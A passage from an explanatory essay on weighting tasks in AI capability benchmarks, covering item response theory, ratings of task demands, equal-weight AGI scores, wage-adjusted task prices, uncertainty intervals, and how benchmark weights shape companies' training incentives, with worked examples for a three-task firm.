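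Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes this as "difficulty-based task weighting", but it doesn't simply give more points for harder tasks. Suppose every model takes the same test, each task is marked right or wrong, and all the tasks have the same slope. The best estimate of a model's capability is the value at which its expected number of successes equals its actual number. Two models that solve the same number of tasks therefore get the same estimate, whichever tasks they solve. If a model solves a hard task but fails an easy one, the surprising failure offsets the surprising success.

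A task's slope measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If all three tasks in the three-task firm had the same slope, model X would rank above model Y because X succeeded at two tasks and Y at one, even if Y's task, contract review, were by far the hardest. If the slopes differ, each success counts in proportion to its task's slope, so Y would rank higher only if the slope for contract review were greater than the other two slopes combined.

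Tasks also provide little information about models that nearly always solve them or nearly always fail. In item response theory, the information from one task is α² × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A task that a model solves 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much as one it solves half the time. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that useful tasks therefore become scarcer and more expensive as models improve, because only highly skilled experts can write them. Their evidence on what these experts cost comes from micro1, a company that supplies them.

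Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Ho and colleagues also think the formula overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, on which few models have done well yet.

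The estimates still passed one useful check, which used no wage data. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between estimated capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon using about 60% of the models that had both, then predicted the horizons of the rest. Estimated capability accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

### Rating what a task demands

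Item response theory can show that a task is hard, but not why. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) instead rates each task on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as quantitative reasoning and modeling other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues are not the group that built OmegaUse-OfficeVal.)

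The remaining two measure what makes a task harder without requiring more thought or knowledge. One is how unusual the task is, since a model may have memorized a familiar one. The other is volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Ten simple additions in one question are harder to get entirely right than a single addition, but the quantitative reasoning is the same. A task price mixes these things together.

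GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, using written descriptions and examples of each level. Five people also rated a sample and reached a consensus, which had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's ratings across the scales.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time when no other demand is higher. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the builders repeated the hardest questions many times, its success rate would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues contrast this with factor analysis, which found three factors in one group of models and only one in another.

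Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also used the ratings to train a simple predictor of failures for each model. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, these predictors beat ones that worked directly from the text of the question.

Invented ratings on two of the scales show how this could work for the three-task firm. The scale for applied fields covers legal and business knowledge.

| | Quantitative reasoning | Applied knowledge |
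|---|---|---|
| Task A: data analysis | 4 | 1 |
| Task B: contract review | 1 | 4 |
| Task C: reconciliation | 2 | 2 |
| Model X's ability | 4.5 | 3 |
| Model Y's ability | 1.5 | 4.5 |

X should usually fail the contract review because it lacks the knowledge, and Y should usually fail the other two tasks because it lacks the quantitative skill. A firm could use these profiles to choose a model for a fourth task that neither has tried. A builder who needs a single score could weight each task in proportion to its highest rating, which gives X 60% and Y 40%. But counting a level-4 task exactly twice as much as a level-2 task is the builder's choice.

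The ratings have been seriously tested on exam-style questions, but not on work that takes days and produces a spreadsheet or a building plan. The first version of the scales also covers only text. Someone would have to rate tasks like those in the Remote Labor Index and check whether the ratings predict which tasks AI systems fail.

### Human solve rates and training time

Cognitive demand is how hard a task is for people, so the most direct way to measure it is to give people the task. If eight out of ten junior lawyers can review a contract as well as a partner can, the review isn't very demanding, whatever the partner charges.

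A solve rate means little unless readers know who took the test. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) collected human results for many AI benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, skilled people without the relevant training scored 22% and experts in the field scored 81%. This gap suggests the questions mainly require specialized training. On abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI, most people score close to 100% without any training.

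Many AI models show the opposite pattern, doing well on the science questions and badly on the puzzles. A single scale of difficulty can't put both people and models in the right order, so the Policy Lab estimated four separate abilities. Its results are still unstable. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test taker and benchmark had a score, and four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. Human solve rates are the right evidence for cognitive demand, but a benchmark builder can't simply use them to measure how hard tasks are for AI.

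Training time is another option when a task is too long to give to many people. O\*NET sorts occupations into five "job zones" by the preparation they require, but the zones cover the whole job and include any training required for a license. A builder would learn more by teaching novices one task and recording how long they need before an expert accepts their work. Few builders could afford to do this for hundreds of tasks, but they could test a sample and check whether cheaper ratings agree with the results.

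### Equal weights for ten abilities

A builder can also avoid estimating weights by weighting every domain equally. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides cognition into ten domains, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and three kinds of memory, and gives each 10% of the score. The domains come from a theory of human abilities that psychologists developed by analyzing more than a century of test results. A score of 100% means an AI system matches a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

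Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately separate this score from economic value. They point out that the iPhone generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

Equal weights are also a value judgment. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that they make a strong claim that all abilities matter equally. Reynolds proposes weights based partly on how closely each ability is related to general intelligence in people, such as 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed. Applying these weights to the domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published would raise GPT-4's total score from 27% to 30% and GPT-5's from 57% to 64%.

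The increase is awkward for Reynolds, who objects that equal weights overrate systems that can't store new memories. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, but Reynolds' illustrative weighting reduces that domain's share from 10% to 7%.

Even equal weights depend on how the builder divides the domains. The underlying theory treats memory storage and retrieval as one broad ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them separately. If they combined the two and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would score 61%.

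The rule for combining scores can matter more than the weights. In an ordinary average, a strong domain makes up for a weak one. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that penalize weak domains more or less heavily:

average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the lowest scores matter more. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (Fourati's figure for the ordinary average) to 24%.

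This is a reasonable way to treat an ability that everything else depends on, but it also requires choosing a value to replace scores of zero. With p close to zero, a single score of zero would pull the whole average down to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million. GPT-5 then scores 16% at p = 0. Replacing zeros with 1% instead would give about 39%.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also argues that builders should disclose how they weight and combine the domains. Wages have one advantage, which is that a builder who takes them from official statistics can't adjust them to favor a particular model.

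### Removing other influences from the hourly rate

Suppose a builder wants to keep wages in a measure of cognitive demand. The earlier equation for pay suggests estimating the irrelevant parts of a wage and taking them out. With data on many workers, a regression could take the form

ln(rate) = b₀ + b₁ × location + b₂ × employer + b₃ × license + b₄ × conditions + g × skill + error

and the builder would then calculate

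adjusted rate = rate / exp(b₁ × location + b₂ × employer + b₃ × license + b₄ × conditions)

The regression needs a measure of skill even though the builder doesn't remove the pay for skill. Licensed workers are often more skilled than unlicensed ones, so without this measure the regression would attribute part of their pay for skill to the license, and the builder would remove that part by mistake.

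The three-task example can show what the adjustment does. The coefficients below are invented and written as multipliers, so 1.25 means a factor raises pay by 25%.

| Factor | Multiplier | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive city | 1.25 | Postdoc, law partner |
| High-paying firm | 1.20 | Law partner |
| Required license | 1.15 | Law partner |
| Long hours | 1.10 | Law partner |
| Freedom to do academic research | 0.75 | Postdoc |

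The law partner's multipliers combine to 1.90, and dividing the $300 rate by that gives about $158. The postdoc's multipliers combine to 0.94, because the discount for research freedom outweighs the premium for the city. None of the multipliers applies to the bookkeeper.

| Task | Hours | Original rate | Adjusted rate | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: data analysis | 10 | $30 | $32 | $320 |
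| B: contract review | 2 | $300 | $158 | $316 |
| C: reconciliation | 4 | $25 | $25 | $100 |

Model X, which completes A and C, now scores 57%, and model Y 43%. With the original prices, Y led 60% to 40%.

The new ranking is only as reliable as the coefficients. If the partner's combined multiplier could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4, X's score could range from 49% to 63%, and Y would outrank X at the low end. A range that wide is realistic for lawyers, because nobody can measure their license premium by comparing states.

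A regression on ordinary wage data would also get some coefficients badly wrong. Working from home was associated with 16% higher pay in survey data, but the call-center experiment implied a 21% discount. A benchmark builder who used the survey figure would divide a remote worker's rate by 1.16 instead of 0.79 and give that person's tasks 32% too little weight. It would be safer to take the coefficients for working conditions from experiments and the rest from the regression.

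### What the adjustment leaves in

After the adjustment, the law partner's rate is still about five times the postdoc's. Some of that gap may reflect legal skill that the regression didn't measure. Some may come from bargaining, a prestigious degree, or clients with so much at stake that they will pay for a tiny advantage. The regression puts all of these into the error term, so it can't separate the unmeasured skill from the other causes.

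A benchmark builder could weight tasks by only the part of pay that measured skill predicts. But a builder with a skill measure good enough for this could use it to weight the tasks directly. Wages would then add only an exchange rate between skills, such as how much analysis is worth one unit of persuasion. Heckman and Scheinkman found evidence that the price of a skill differs between industries, which suggests that no single exchange rate exists.

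The adjustment also doesn't correct for how jobs bundle tasks together. For an accountant who earns $43.75 an hour for a mix of routine entries and tax questions, removing a 15% license premium lowers the rate for both to $38.04. The entries still cost 52% more than the $25 a clerk would charge, and the tax questions still cost far less than a specialist's $100.

Nor does an adjusted wage say anything about AI. The builder can test that connection by adding hourly pay to METR's equation for the chance of success:

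ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(hours) − δ × ln(adjusted rate)

If δ is clearly above zero, AI systems fail more often at better-paid tasks of the same length. Adding the ratings of each task's demands would then show whether pay predicts anything that the ratings don't. If δ is close to zero, the hourly rate shouldn't be part of a difficulty weight.

For labor cost, the builder should leave the rates alone, because a firm that replaces the partner's two hours saves the whole $600.

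### Safeguards for any weighting

Whatever weights a builder prefers, publishing scores under several of them shows readers how much depends on the choice. For the three-task firm, the results would be:

| Weight | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67% | 33% |
| Hours | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Task price | 40% | 60% |
| Adjusted price | 57% | 43% |
| Highest demand rating | 60% | 40% |

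Y scores higher only when tasks are weighted by their full price. Y is still the better choice for a reader who wants to cut labor costs, but the table is weak evidence that Y is the more capable model.

Each score also needs an uncertainty interval. The builder can redraw the tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the scores. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results shows how much the score depends on which tasks were in the test. To compare two models, the builder should calculate the difference between their scores in each round, since both models took the same tasks. The builder can also draw the prices or coefficients from their plausible ranges in each round, so that the interval includes uncertainty about them.

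Capping each task's share of the total weight keeps one expensive task from dominating the score. In a dollar-weighted GDPval, limiting just the most expensive task to 1% of the total would raise the effective number of tasks from 110 to about 169. However, a capped score no longer measures the share of labor cost.

The most demanding safeguard is to test the score against an outcome outside the benchmark. The builder should fix the weights in advance, use the scores to predict that outcome, and check whether equal weights predict it just as well. If they do, the more complicated weights have no advantage.

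The outcome has to match the quantity that the builder set out to measure. In *Position*, a paper on predicting AI's effects on labor, Lee (2026) lists possible outcomes such as productivity, pay, hours and employment, and stresses that capability does not imply adoption. A firm with disorganized data or wary managers may not use a capable model, so employment figures are a poor test of a capability score. A better test is whether the score predicts which new tasks the model completes. A score for labor cost is better compared with the savings of firms that already use the model.

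### Weights as training incentives

AI companies train their models partly to do well on popular benchmarks, so a benchmark's weights can influence what models learn. Suppose a company wants to earn as many dollars as possible on the American half of $OneMillion-Bench. If one more percentage point of success costs the same in every field, training for healthcare earns 4.3 times as much as training for natural science, because healthcare tasks have a higher average price.

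*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) works out which weights a builder should choose if companies respond in this way. In the simplest case, the benchmark has a single item with weight v. The company raises its performance on the item by x × v, at a cost of ½ × x × v², where x measures how easy the item is to improve. Performance also varies by chance, with variance s, and a company with risk aversion r treats that risk as a further cost of ½ × r × s × v².

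If society values each unit of improvement at w, the builder wants to maximize

w × x × v − ½ × x × v² − ½ × r × s × v²

and the best weight is

v = w × x / (x + r × s)

Without noise, the weight should equal the social value. With noise, items that are hard to improve should get less weight, because a company would need a large reward to take the risk. Suppose two items are equally valuable, with w = 1 and r × s = 1 for both. If x is 4 for the easier item and 0.25 for the harder one, their best weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

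With many items, an improvement in one can help others, and the formula becomes

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

where M records how training for each item affects the rest, and Σ records the noise.

Haupt and colleagues then examined standard multiple-choice benchmarks, basing social value on a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to automate or help with. Every mathematics item in their comparison had lower social value and cost more to improve than at least one general-knowledge item. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve about half of all items, while further pretraining (more of the initial training on large amounts of text) was cheapest for only 14%. The median cost of improving that 14% was 29 times as high as for the items where fine-tuning was cheapest. Equal weights could therefore steer companies toward items that are cheap to improve, even if others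 matter more.

The result for mathematics depends heavily on whose preferences count. The survey leaves out scientists who use AI, and Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' preferences don't cover all of social welfare. A benchmark with these weights would have discouraged training in mathematics, where AI produced some of its most striking results in 2026. The cost and noise estimates also come from models far smaller than the leading ones.

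The best weight for guiding training can conflict with the best weight for measuring capability. The formula gives less weight to tasks that are expensive to improve, even though such a task may reveal a lot about which model is more capable. A builder who cares about both purposes should publish a separate score for each.

Rewarding difficulty alone would create another problem, because difficult tasks can be useless. A builder could fill a benchmark with requests to alphabetize the third letters of names in a phone book, and a company might train its model to do this very well. Item response theory offers some protection because it assigns a low slope, and therefore little weight, to a task that strong models solve no more often than weak ones, but a useless task can still separate strong models from weak ones.

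Builders of a better benchmark would decide separately which tasks to include and how to score them. Pay is useful evidence that somebody wants a task done, so it can help builders choose tasks, as long as they also look for valuable work that wages don't reflect, such as basic research and unpaid care. The contract review would then be included because clients need it, and the partner's $300 rate would not affect the capability score.
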